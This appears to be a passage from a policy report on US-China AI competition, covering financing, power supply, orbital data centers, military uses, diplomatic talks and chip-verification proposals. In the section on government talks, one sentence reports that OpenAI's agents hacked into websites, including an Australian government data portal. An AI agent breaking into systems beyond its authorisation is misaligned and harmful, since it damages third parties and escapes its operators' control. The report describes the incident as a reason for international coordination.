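The companies are borrowing to keep building. In November 2026, the Bank of England estimated that hyperscalers would issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is over twice as much as in 2025 and about 8% of all borrowing by companies with good credit ratings. Other deals keep debt off the companies' balance sheets. Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026) reports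 that SpaceX arranged $32 billion of debt in November to get access to chips.

Some of the financing is circular, meaning that a supplier helps its customers buy its products. If Nvidia guarantees the debts of a data center company, lenders will charge that company less interest, and it can buy more Nvidia chips. Nvidia's sales rise, which makes the industry look healthier and encourages more lending. But if the data center can't find enough users, Nvidia loses a customer and has to cover that customer's debts. Meta plans to sell $95 billion of securities with support from the AI chipmakers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that such arrangements make it hard to tell how much demand for AI really exists.

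The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said this made trouble in one part of the financial system more likely to spread. The bank also considered share prices "stretched" even after their recent falls, according to Milliken and Seers's Reuters article *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. Major share indices had fallen only about 4% to 6% over three months, the article notes. Chip shares had dropped the most, with the PHLX index of chip stocks losing about a quarter of its value over October and November, according to the financial site 24/7 Wall St.

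Whether the spending pays off depends on future revenue. Goldman expects six American companies to invest $1.73 trillion in AI computing in 2026 and 2027. To earn a 15% return, they would need about $1.42 trillion in revenue from that investment between 2028 and 2030, or roughly $470 billion a year. The three largest cloud businesses already have $1.69 trillion in unfilled orders, which makes the target look reachable. But Zhao points out that a large share of those orders comes from a few AI developers, who can pay only if investors keep funding them.

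The calculation also assumes that chips stay useful for five years. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data center costs about $8.5 billion a year to own and run, or about $13 billion if its servers and network equipment last only three years.

An American lead based on spending is easy to lose because chips go out of date quickly. If investors lost interest in AI in 2027, the chips they had already paid for would keep running, but most would be out of date by the early 2030s. By contrast, railroads that went bankrupt in the nineteenth century left tracks that other companies used for decades.

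A sudden halt seems unlikely, though. Moody's thinks the large companies on both sides have enough cash to keep up heavy spending for 12 to 24 months without much harm to their credit. It also expects several of them, both Chinese and American, to spend more than they take in. Smaller builders and AI developers that depend on new funding would have to cut back first. As of late October, the biggest companies had barely changed their plans for 2026.

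### Electricity

China is expanding its power supply much faster than the United States. When OpenAI asked for 100 gigawatts a year, it pointed out that China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, while the United States had added 51. Much of the Chinese total was solar and wind power, so the difference in usable electricity was smaller.

Consumption gives a fairer comparison. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026) forecasts that electricity demand will grow 5.5% in China and close to 2% in the United States in 2026. China uses more than 10,000 terawatt-hours a year and the United States a little over 4,000, so demand would rise by at least 550 terawatt-hours in China and about 80 in the United States. China's increase would be enough to run more than 60 gigawatts of equipment around the clock, more than all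 the data centers in the United States could draw at the end of 2025.

According to Interactive Brokers, spare capacity on American grids has also fallen, from 26% to 19% in five years, and data centers already use 6% of the country's electricity, a share that Goldman expects to reach 11% by 2030. Grid operators usually want at least 15% spare capacity for heat waves and breakdowns. Bloomberg's *Goldman Sachs Warns US Grids Face Power Crunch by 2030* (2026) reports that Samantha Dart, who helps lead Goldman's commodities research, warned in January 2026 that almost all American grids would lack enough spare capacity by 2030.

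Connecting a new power plant to the American grid typically takes longer than building a large data center. The large sites that Epoch AI tracks took one to 3.6 years to get from the start of construction to one gigawatt. New American power plants have typically taken about five years to get from requesting a grid connection to selling electricity, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. In late 2025 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said the company had chips it couldn't plug in because it lacked finished sites with power. In October 2026 Microsoft cut its planned spending for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity.

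Builders are getting around the grid by generating their own power, usually with gas turbines beside the data center. This costs more, but electricity is a small part of the total cost. Epoch AI's model of a one-gigawatt site assumes a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour and servers that draw 71% of their maximum power on average, with another 14% for cooling and other equipment. That comes to about 7.1 billion kilowatt-hours a year, or $590 million, which is 7% of the site's yearly cost. Even if the price of electricity tripled, the yearly cost would rise by only about 14%, which a company with billions of dollars' worth of idle chips would pay. Getting the turbines is harder, because manufacturers have long waiting lists. A few companies want to avoid the grid entirely by putting data centers in orbit.

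### Local opposition

Many Americans oppose having a data center nearby because of the noise, the water use, the pollution from gas turbines and the cost of new power lines. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks these disputes, counted $98 billion worth of projects that opponents blocked or delayed between late March and June 2025, more than in the previous two years combined. But a blocked project can still go ahead. In August 2025 Tucson's city council unanimously rejected a large data center that needed the city's water. The developer switched to a design that used little water and continued the project outside the city limits.

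Rising electricity bills have broadened the opposition. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states from Illinois to New Jersey, pays power plants to be available when demand is high. The price it pays rose from about $29 per megawatt per day for the year starting in June 2024 to $329 for the year starting in June 2026, and PJM's independent monitor blamed data centers for much of the increase. Households pay part of this cost even if they live far from any data center. Politicians can reduce the anger by making data centers pay for their own power supply, which the large companies can afford.

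Opposition to data centers has probably affected where companies build more than how much they build, but that could change. In September 2026, Goldman's strategists listed restrictions on data center construction among the possible limits on future spending, along with shortages of power, workers and memory chips, according to Al Bayan's *1.2 تريليون دولار إنفاق عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي في 2027*.

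Chinese developers face much less resistance. According to Moody's, local governments in China offer cheap land, access to renewable power and quick approvals. Rui Ma, founder of the media company Tech Buzz China, toured the country's AI industry in 2025 and told Fortune (2025) that people there no longer debated whether data centers would have enough power.

### Whether China's power surplus will decide the contest

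Some analysts expect electricity to matter more than money in the end. Goldman forecasts that by 2030 China will probably have about 400 gigawatts of spare capacity, three times what all the world's data centers will need (Energy Connects, *Goldman Sees China Power Push Giving It Edge Over US in*, 2025). That global comparison is already out of date, since the IEA now expects American and Chinese data centers alone to reach 167 gigawatts by then. But 400 gigawatts would still be about six times the capacity the IEA forecasts for China's data centers. The Chinese government also seems to want data centers to buy surplus wind and solar power (Ma, *Are Data Centers the Solution to China’s Renewables Excess Capacity?*, 2026). If chips became plentiful, China could expand quickly while American builders waited for turbines and grid connections.

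The AI Futures Project replies that a country needs AI chips before it needs electricity to run them. Current figures support this. China has more than half as much data center capacity as the United States but far less AI computing power, about a seventh as much by Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate and about a fifth by the Epoch AI data that Heffernan cites. Moody's likewise considers access to advanced hardware China's biggest constraint. Extra electricity lets China run weaker, less efficient chips, but only as many as it can make, buy or smuggle.

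The United States has the opposite problem. Its companies can get the chips but may not have enough electricity to run them all. They can reduce that shortage by paying more for power, whereas Chinese companies can't buy enough advanced chips at any price. The chip shortage should therefore limit China more than the power shortage limits the United States over the next few years.

This could change around 2030. The AI Futures Project thinks China may make large numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s if Washington enforces its controls poorly. If Goldman is right, most American grids will have no spare power by then. The project expects the most important advances in AI to come in 2027 or 2028, but it concedes that China would be in a strong position if they came later.

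## The case for putting data centers in orbit

Some American companies and officials want to get around the shortage of power and building sites by moving data centers into orbit. An orbital data center is a group of satellites that carry AI chips, run on sunlight and exchange data by laser. Elon Musk and NASA head Jared Isaacman see these satellites as a substitute for data centers on the ground, and Musk's company SpaceX now has a license for up to a million of them. Most Chinese projects start with the smaller job of processing satellites' pictures and measurements in orbit before sending anything to Earth. Both countries already have AI chips working in orbit, but only on a handful of satellites.

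### Two reasons to go to orbit

At Davos in January 2026, Musk said space would be the "lowest-cost place to put AI" within a few years, according to Fox News' *China vs SpaceX in race for space AI data centers*. He expected solar panels to produce about five times as much power in orbit as on the ground.

That ratio is realistic. Sunlight above the atmosphere delivers 1,361 watts per square meter (Marcy, 2026, *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth*), and a satellite that follows the line between day and night can stay in sunlight almost all the time. A panel on the ground gets about 1,000 watts per square meter at noon under a clear sky, but nights and clouds reduce the average to perhaps a fifth to a quarter of that. The panel in orbit therefore gets between five and seven times as much light.

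But electricity is only about 7% of the yearly cost of a large data center on the ground, so free power alone would save little. Speed is a better reason, since a company that builds in orbit needs no grid connection, gas turbines or zoning permit. Isaacman made this argument in August 2026, when he said that the United States should use the "free fusion reactor" of the sun to win the AI race, as The Vanguard USA reported. SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) adds an argument about scale. The company expects Starship, its large reusable rocket, to carry millions of tons to orbit each year, which would let it add computing power faster than builders on the ground can.

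Local opposition to data centers on Earth has made orbital ones more attractive. In a summer 2026 Fox News poll, 70% of voters opposed building AI data centers in their area. *As Electorate Rejects Terrestrial Data Centers, Satellite Industry Considers Space Compute* (Saxena, 2026) reports that on November 3, voters in 10 states backed restrictions on data centers.

China has more spare electricity than the United States and less local resistance to data centers, so it has less need to put them in orbit. Its orbital projects mostly address a shortage of bandwidth, since satellites collect far more data than their radio links can send down. PEGA-SUS1, an experimental satellite that China launched on September 20, 2026, is meant to get around this limit by processing data on board. If it photographs a possible wildfire, it could check for a fire itself, estimate the area and send down only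 the result, according to China Daily's *AI heads to space as orbital computing gathers momentum* (2026).

Such work can also take very little computing power. OrbitsEdge, a startup in Florida, has designed a computer for satellites that weighs less than 4.4 pounds and draws 10 watts, while an H100 draws 700. China can make chips for small jobs like this, so American export controls should matter much less here than for training large models. City News Service's *China-US Competition in Frontier Tech Lifts Off into Space Orbit* also describes China as strong in low-power chips that withstand radiation.

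### What flies and what is only planned

The table below draws mainly on Marcy's list of American license applications, The Vanguard USA, Xin's *China targets new space-based computing network* (2026), and Blogspan, a German blog that repeats financing figures from the trade publication SpaceNews. The satellite counts for Three-Body and Tiansuan date from July 2026.

| Project | In orbit | Funding | Announced |
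|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX (Starmind) | Nothing yet | SpaceX's own cash | Up to 1 million satellites |
| Google (Project Suncatcher) | One test satellite, October 2026 | Google's own money, amount unknown | Two prototypes by early 2027 |
| Starcloud | One satellite with an Nvidia H100, November 2025 | Nvidia and others, amount unknown | Up to 88,000 satellites |
| Blue Origin | Nothing yet | Amount unknown | 51,600 satellites |
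| Three-Body | 12 satellites, May 2025 | 5 billion yuan ($730 million) promised by the Bank of China | 2,800 satellites by 2035 |
| Tiansuan | 8 satellites | Amount unknown | 300 satellites |
| Orbital Chenguang | Nothing reported | 57.7 billion yuan ($8.4 billion) in credit lines | More than one gigawatt of computing |
| Xingshu | Nothing reported | Amount unknown | About 1,000 satellites |

### SpaceX

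On January 30, 2026, SpaceX applied for its million satellites, compared with only about 17,000 satellites of any kind in orbit today. Three days later it took over xAI, Musk's AI company, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The merger gave SpaceX a large in-house user of computing power, so it can start launching satellites before it has outside customers for them.

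Musk published the design of the first model, AI1, in June. It had solar wings 70 meters across and could supply up to 150 kilowatts to its chips. According to *One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts*, an article on the investment site Live Trading News, each satellite will now supply 175 kilowatts on average and 250 at peak. A million of them would supply an average of 175 gigawatts, well above the roughly 108 gigawatts that the IEA expects all data centers on Earth to draw on average by 2030.

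On December 1, Nvidia presented the computer for these satellites, Kyber Galaxy, which it designed with SpaceX. It combines 72 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, weighs about half a metric ton and takes up a third as much space as the ground version, according to Mediasat's *Nvidia unveils supercomputer for orbital data centers* (2026). Developers can program it with CUDA. *The heart of Starmind* (Wall, 2026) reports that other satellite builders may be able to use it too.

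Nvidia plans to have Kyber Galaxy in orbit in 2027, but says some of the products it presented are still in development. SpaceX says it is building a factory in Texas that could start making AI1 satellites by the thousand in late 2027. It told investors in May that it expected to begin deploying satellites as early as 2028, according to CBS News' *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites to build data centers*.

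All of this depends on Starship, which is still in testing. In July 2026 a Starship released 20 satellites on a test flight, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). In November SpaceX caught a returning Starship with mechanical arms at its Texas launch site, but the booster had exploded the day before, the Los Angeles Times reported in *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026).

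The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which assigns radio frequencies to American satellites, approved Starmind on November 25, 2026. SpaceX had asked for an exemption from the usual deployment deadlines, according to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026). The agency set deadlines anyway, which Smith (2026), in *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*, lists:

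- one satellite by November 2033
- 10% of the total by November 2035
- half by November 2038
- the rest by November 2040

The first deadline is easy to meet, but the last is extremely hard. To meet the last one, SpaceX would have to launch more than 200 satellites a day for almost 13 years if it started at the beginning of 2028. It has launched a little over 10,000 Starlink internet satellites in its history. SpaceX could lose the authorization if it misses the deadlines.

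The approval is also narrower than the headlines suggested. TechRadar's *FCC clears SpaceX's 1-million-satellite Starmind constellation* explains that it covers the satellites' backup radio links. It allows orbits only up to 1,002 kilometers, about half the height SpaceX requested. The FCC has not yet accepted SpaceX's plan for disposing of satellites above 600 kilometers. Every satellite in the sample layout SpaceX submitted in March was above 680 kilometers, so the lack of an accepted disposal plan could delay most of the system.

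That layout would also leave many of the satellites without the promised constant sunlight. About half would fly in orbits tilted 30 degrees from the equator and spend up to a third of each orbit in the Earth's shadow, where they would need batteries or have to do less work.

Amazon, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society had asked the FCC to reject the application. Amazon called the plan speculative, while others worried about collisions and the loss of dark skies. SpaceX replied that its satellites would fill only 0.005% of the space between 500 and 2,000 kilometers up, but that is a poor measure of collision risk, because the satellites would be concentrated in a few narrow bands and cross one another's paths at several kilometers per second. The FCC said effects on astronomy and the environment were outside its jurisdiction, so no American agency has settled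 the objections on those grounds.

### The other American projects

Google is moving more cautiously. Its Project Suncatcher will put the company's own AI chips on small groups of satellites. A SpaceX rocket launched Google's test satellite on October 2, according to *Orbital data centres risk military attacks as AI drives computing demand* (Doyle and Pashankar, 2026). *Google Orders Heavy-Lift Launch for Project Suncatcher from Blue Origin* (Jewett, 2026) reports that in November Google booked a launch for the project on New Glenn, the large rocket made by Jeff Bezos's company Blue Origin.

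Starcloud, an Nvidia-backed startup, has done the most in orbit so far. It launched an H100 in November 2025 and used it to train an AI model, apparently the first trained in space, according to Realtid's *Framtidens datacenter flyttar ut i rymden*. One H100 can train only a very small model, so this showed little beyond the fact that the chip works in orbit. Starcloud plans its first commercial mission for 2027. Another startup, Cowboy Space, intends to launch a cluster of Nvidia's GB200 chips in April 2027 to process weather data and work for an AI company it has not named.

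Blue Origin and Starcloud have only filed applications, with Starcloud's covering 88,000 satellites. The FCC had approved neither when it approved Starmind. These applications are weak evidence of what the companies will build, because filing for many satellites costs little and keeps a company's options open.

### The Chinese projects

Zhejiang Lab, a state-backed research institute in Hangzhou, and ADA Space, a company in Chengdu, lead the Three-Body Computing Constellation. Its 12 satellites have run ten AI models. In November 2025 the team installed Qwen3, Alibaba's language model, and got answers in under two minutes, according to the company and Chinese state media. That is fast enough for a fire warning, though slow for a chatbot. In July 2026, two of the satellites stayed connected by laser for more than a week while up to 1,000 kilometers apart. Satellites need such links to work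 together as one computer.

Three-Body is still far from its planned size. Zhejiang Lab wants 100 satellites by 2027, and ADA Space wants 1,000 by 2030. Of the 2,800 planned for 2035, 2,400 would run models and 400 would train them. The second and third groups were due to launch in 2026, according to China in Space's *China's Space Enterprises Quietly Lead in-Space AI Compute Capabilities*, but in July Xin still counted only the first dozen satellites.

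The Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications leads Tiansuan, which recently began offering a regular experimental service. Fudan University and a Shanghai company announced the newer Xingshu in July 2026 and hope to rent out computing power in orbit by the hour to governments, shipping companies and banks.

Orbital Chenguang, a Beijing startup, has the Chinese plan closest to Musk's. It wants to put large data centers in near-constant sunlight 700 to 800 kilometers above Earth. It intends to develop the basic technology by 2027, connect its satellites with computing on the ground between 2028 and 2030, and finish the data centers by 2035. Its one-gigawatt target equals the power of about 5,700 SpaceX satellites at 175 kilowatts each, or less than 1% of Starmind. The state-owned rocket maker CASC has also described a five-year plan for "gigawatt-class" computing in space, but Realtid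 notes that the documents behind it are not public and that nobody has independently confirmed the plan.

In June 2026 Beijing also gained a Space Intelligent Computing Research Institute, which aims to become the national center for space computing and help the industry reach 100 billion yuan (about $14 billion) in revenue by 2030. Wang Shangguang, a computer scientist at the university behind Tiansuan, described the Chinese industry as "small, weak and fragmented" and called for central bodies to coordinate it. The range of plans supports his description. Dreame, best known for robot vacuum cleaners, has announced plans for two million satellites, twice as many as SpaceX plans.

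### Who pays

American investors are funding SpaceX's plan by buying its shares. The company set out to raise $75 billion in June 2026, and its shares rose 19% on their first day of trading, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026) reported that the company had $100 billion in cash and securities by August. That money must also pay for Starship, Starlink and data centers on the ground.

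SpaceX has income from computing too. Google agreed to pay it $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029, about $30 billion in all, to use roughly 110,000 Nvidia chips. These chips are on the ground, and the deal is mainly evidence that Google is short of computing power, although City News Service treats it as support for orbital computing.

SpaceX was more cautious with investors than Musk was at Davos. It warned that its orbital computing plans "may not achieve commercial viability", according to The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026). American law requires companies to list such risks, and doing so protects them from lawsuits. The warning therefore does not mean that SpaceX expects to fail, but it leaves shareholders to bear the loss if the plans fail.

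The Chinese projects rely more on state banks and local governments. Twelve financial institutions, including the Bank of China and the Agricultural Bank of China, reportedly promised credit to Orbital Chenguang, which is backed by an institute that Beijing's science commission supports. That credit and the money for Three-Body total about $9 billion, less than a tenth of SpaceX's cash, and the credit is only a promise to lend. The European Space Policy Institute could not verify the Orbital Chenguang figure and found it surprisingly large for such a young company, according to Realtid.

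Loans are as poor a fit for a startup like Orbital Chenguang as they are for a young chipmaker, because it may earn nothing for years. The banks probably expect the government to support the company if it runs into trouble. Such support could keep the project going longer than private lenders would, but it gives the company less reason to stop if the idea doesn't work.

### Military uses

Orbital computing may help armed forces before it helps AI companies, because analyzing surveillance images takes far fewer satellites than replacing data centers. The US Space Force counts more than 510 satellites that China's military can already use for intelligence and surveillance, according to Mint's *China closes the satellite gap in space race with the US*. Clayton Swope of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the paper that China "now can do a lot of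 what the U.S. can do from space." AI can search the images for ships and aircraft, and running it on the satellite would save time.

Normally a satellite has to send the whole image to the ground before anyone can look for a target, and it often has to wait until it passes over a receiving station. With a good enough computer on board, it could find a ship itself and send down only the position. The delay matters because an aircraft carrier traveling at 30 knots covers about 56 kilometers in an hour, so an hour after the picture is taken it could be anywhere in an area of roughly 9,700 square kilometers. After one minute, that area is less than 3 square kilometers.

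Most published uses of the Chinese constellations are civilian, such as weather forecasts and disaster warnings, but fire-detection software is a step toward software that can find ships. *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), a University of Virginia paper, describes Three-Body as part of a broader Chinese military and intelligence strategy. It also argues that orbital data centers could be worth having for national security even if they cost more than data centers on the ground, partly because they would be physically separate from ground facilities.

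American companies also see a market in defense. Rick Ward, the founder of OrbitsEdge, expects defense agencies to be among the first customers and gives early warning as an example of how they would use it. Deepak Sachdeva, whom the organizers of a September 2026 conference identified as the US Air Force's chief information officer, said there that orbital computing would be ready for demanding military work in about 12 to 18 months. He also thought China might deploy it faster.

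Military use would make the satellites targets. Armies can bury a ground-based data center or surround it with air defenses, but a satellite follows a predictable path in plain view. The astrophysicist Jonathan McDowell told Doyle and Pashankar that orbital data centers would become "very much military targets" if they helped aim missile defenses. China and the United States have both tested weapons that can destroy satellites from the ground. Using one against an orbital data center would also be risky for the attacker, because the sunniest orbits are popular with imaging satellites and the debris could hit the attacker's own satellites.

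## The case against running this as a race

Denying China chips, selling it chips, outbuilding it and moving data centers to orbit are all meant to put or keep one country ahead. Critics of the race doubt that being ahead would make either country safer. Some think the race has become an excuse for not regulating AI. Others fear that it makes a war over Taiwan more likely. Still others think both countries would gain more from limiting dangerous AI together. Washington's official view is very different. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side in AI talks with China, said America's "biggest risk" on AI is China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).

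### A lead that is never large enough

Several people in Washington told Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organization GovAI, that a bigger lead over China would make them more comfortable with slowing AI down. When Qian asked how big the lead had to be, nobody had a clear answer.

Without a target for how large the lead should be, any lead can seem too small. American models have stayed ahead by months on general tests, but people keep finding other reasons to think China is about to catch up, such as its engineers, its electricity or its data. Qian argues that many of these fears confuse plans with achievements. Of 100 Chinese-born or Chinese-trained AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, for example, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. China's supposed advantage in data is doubtful too, because Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of the web and developers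 in both countries train on much the same, mostly Western, text. But a new fear can replace each one that fades, so people can put off regulation forever by insisting that the United States must get ahead first.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this bargain the "Regulation Sacrifice". In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, whose supporters warned that the country would otherwise lose to China. The ban did not become law. Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, argues that giving up safety rules makes sense only if three things are true:

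- The extra speed produces a lasting lead. Abiri replies that rivals catch up within months.
- Safety rules slow companies down a lot. Abiri replies that good rules often help, but much of the research behind this concerns environmental regulation, which is weak evidence about AI.
- The lead makes the country safer. Abiri replies that AI without safeguards also helps hackers and people trying to make biological weapons, so a country could win the race and still be in more danger.

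Qian thinks the United States' lead over China has lasted, while Abiri, using figures from early 2025, thinks such leads quickly disappear. Either view can support regulation, since a secure lead leaves room for safety rules and a short-lived one isn't worth much sacrifice. Regulation is harder to justify if the United States stays ahead only as long as its companies keep going at full speed.

Amodei replies that American companies need a lead in order to slow down, because if they slow down by more than their lead, Chinese companies will pass them. That follows if China doesn't slow down too. There is also a little evidence that being ahead makes governments more willing to talk. Chan, the Brookings fellow, thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead made it easier for him to approve AI talks with China. But the lead hasn't led him to support a slowdown. Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue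 to discuss AI incidents* reports that a few weeks before the September summit, he asked American companies not to slow down, so that they would stay ahead of China.

### What safety rules would cost

A country can also accept the race and still regulate AI. Scott Alexander's 2025 Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates the cost of laws such as California's SB 53, which mainly require large AI companies to publish safety policies, test for dangerous abilities and report what they find.

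Alexander started by guessing that METR spends $5 million a year and Apollo Research $15 million. Both are nonprofits that test AI models. He allowed $25 million for a large company to do similar work. He thought training a model like GPT-6 would cost at least $25 billion, so testing would add about 0.1%. People at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would bring the total closer to 1%. He added another 1% for outside audits and location checks on chips, the rules he expected campaigners to ask for next.

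If the United States can use ten times as much computing power as China to train a model, rules that raise American costs by 2% would reduce that to 10 ÷ 1.02, or about 9.8 times. The tenfold figure is now too high, but this hardly affects the argument. Epoch AI's more recent estimate is about seven times, which the same rules would reduce to about 6.9. Alexander points out that large chip sales to China would shrink the American advantage far more.

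Alexander's estimate is based on rough budgets and private conversations, and it is least reliable on delay. He equates a tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years. A rule that delayed every new model by three months would use up an eighth to a quarter of that lead, however little the tests cost. His estimate therefore supports the rules he looked at, but not the longer slowdown that Amodei wants.

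Some safety rules could even help the United States stay ahead. Better security at AI companies makes it harder for Chinese spies to steal models, and location checks would make chips harder to smuggle.

### Retaliation and Taiwan

Controls on one side have led to controls on the other. China answered American chip restrictions with limits on rare earths and other minerals, and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) says China also retaliated against American chipmakers. The trade truce of late 2025 suspended some of these measures, but in June 2026 Bessent again threatened to respond to any attempt to "weaponise supply chains".

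The greater fear is a war over Taiwan. American AI companies already depend on TSMC more than Chinese ones do. The more Washington cuts China off from TSMC, the less China's AI industry would lose if a war or blockade closed TSMC's factories, so export controls weaken one of China's reasons to leave Taiwan alone.

A policy meant to secure a decisive American lead could also lead China to cut off the United States' supply of chips. If Chinese leaders believed, as Anthropic does, that AI may soon change the military balance, and saw no way to catch up, they might decide to stop the American buildup while they still could. An obvious way to do that would be to blockade Taiwan, which would stop chips from reaching the United States.

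This reasoning is plausible, but there's little evidence that Chinese leaders think this way. In November 2026, Xi told Trump that the United States should do the "right thing" on Taiwan to avoid major setbacks in relations, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026). But Beijing claimed Taiwan long before anyone made AI chips there, and CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) found that Xi's similar warnings in May largely repeated earlier Chinese statements. A war would also do enormous damage to the rest of China's economy, which still depends on imported chips.

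The November rule on remote access was a small test of how Beijing reacts. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the rule, but Xi still met Trump three days later. The two countries' armed forces also held talks on crisis communication in Washington that month and on safety at sea in Shanghai, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). So far, tighter chip controls have brought economic retaliation but no visible military response. Even a small increase in the risk of war would still matter, because the harm from a war could far exceed the benefit of the controls.

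### What the two governments have discussed

Neither government wants terrorists making biological weapons with AI, or AI agents acting outside human control. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. If American agents broke into Chinese infrastructure in the same way, Washington would have to convince Beijing that it hadn't ordered an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in the article, thinks it is unclear how Washington would do that.

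The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Xi and President Biden agreed that humans must control any decision to fire nuclear weapons. Little more followed until the governments started a new dialogue in 2026:

- **May:** Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a dialogue. Bessent said one aim was to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.
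- **September:** Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, led the first round in the United States, according to the Taiwanese news site UDN. During Xi's state visit the governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents, as China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) records.
- **November:** Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Bessent announced this on television, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting includes it. The governments scheduled another round of the dialogue for November 27.

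These are modest steps. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, says it isn't clear which incidents would justify using the new channel. Bessent expects the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing these methods could be useful, but it doesn't commit either side to holding a model back. Before the September summit, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and that China did too. Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

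Chinese officials describe the contest in gentler terms than American officials do. Financial Express' *US-China talks* reports that Xi, at the White House in September, compared healthy competition to a race in which each side tries to catch up with the other, without winners and losers. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said fairness meant "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage", according to *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, a Los Angeles Times supplement that presents Chinese official views. Scholars at Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising.

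This language also serves China's interests. China is behind in chips, so it has more to gain than the United States if neither side seeks a large advantage, and CSIS thinks Beijing wants to head off new export controls and buy time. Meanwhile, China is spending heavily to strengthen its own position. Its interest in safety may still be sincere, since a government that values control has good reason to fear AI it can't control.

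Chinese scholars disagree about how chips fit into the AI talks. He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization wants Washington to address the harm done by its new restrictions. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggests discussing chip exports in separate meetings, which might improve the atmosphere of the talks. But an agreement to limit the most dangerous AI would probably have to cover chips eventually, because they are much easier to count than algorithms.

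### How an agreement over chips could work

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) borrows from the rules for nuclear technology. Each sensitive nuclear product has between 6 and 59 makers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. A few firms could therefore account for most new chips.

Belfield proposes four institutions. Governments would first require AI companies to report large training runs and data centers. An International AI Agency would set common standards and check that countries enforced them, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, only countries that met the standards could import the best chips. The United States and its allies might also train the most advanced models in a joint project. Some reporting rules exist, but the international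 institutions are still proposals.

An agreement between the United States and China could use parts of this plan. Foundries would give each advanced chip a unique number and enter it in a shared register. Owners would declare their large data centers and the chips in them. Inspectors would visit the data centers and compare the chips with the register.

Inspectors wouldn't need to check every chip. Suppose a country declared a million chips but had secretly moved 50,000 of them, or 5%. If inspectors picked 100 of the declared chips at random and asked to see them, the chance of finding all 100 in place would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

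Location checks could cover the time between visits. A trusted server sends a chip a coded question and measures how long the answer takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the signal has traveled at most 3,000 kilometers there and back. The chip must therefore be within 1,500 kilometers of the server, so it can't be in mainland China. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

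Ansari reviewed 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware and rated how ready each one was. The table gives the most relevant.

| Method | What it would do | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Trade records | Trace shipments of chips | Usable now |
| Power and heat monitoring | Find large data centers | Usable now, but can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing |
| Physical inspection | Check declared chips and sites | Usable now |
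| Chip register | Record who has each chip | Needs engineering, but no basic research |
| Location checks by signal timing | Show roughly where a chip is | Needs engineering, but no basic research |
| Meters on chips | Count the operations a chip performs | Needs research and development |
| Proof of training | Let inspectors check how a company trained a model | Needs research and development |
| Remote off-switches | Disable chips that break the rules | Needs research and development |
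| Joint approval | Stop a training run unless several governments sign | Speculative |

The monitoring methods that are ready can show how many chips a country has and where they are, but most methods for showing what the chips are doing are not ready. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that record its operations, but engineers designed them for finding faults, and an owner could tamper with them. Software can recognize AI training from a data center's activity with 95% accuracy, but researchers haven't tested it properly against operators who try to disguise their work.

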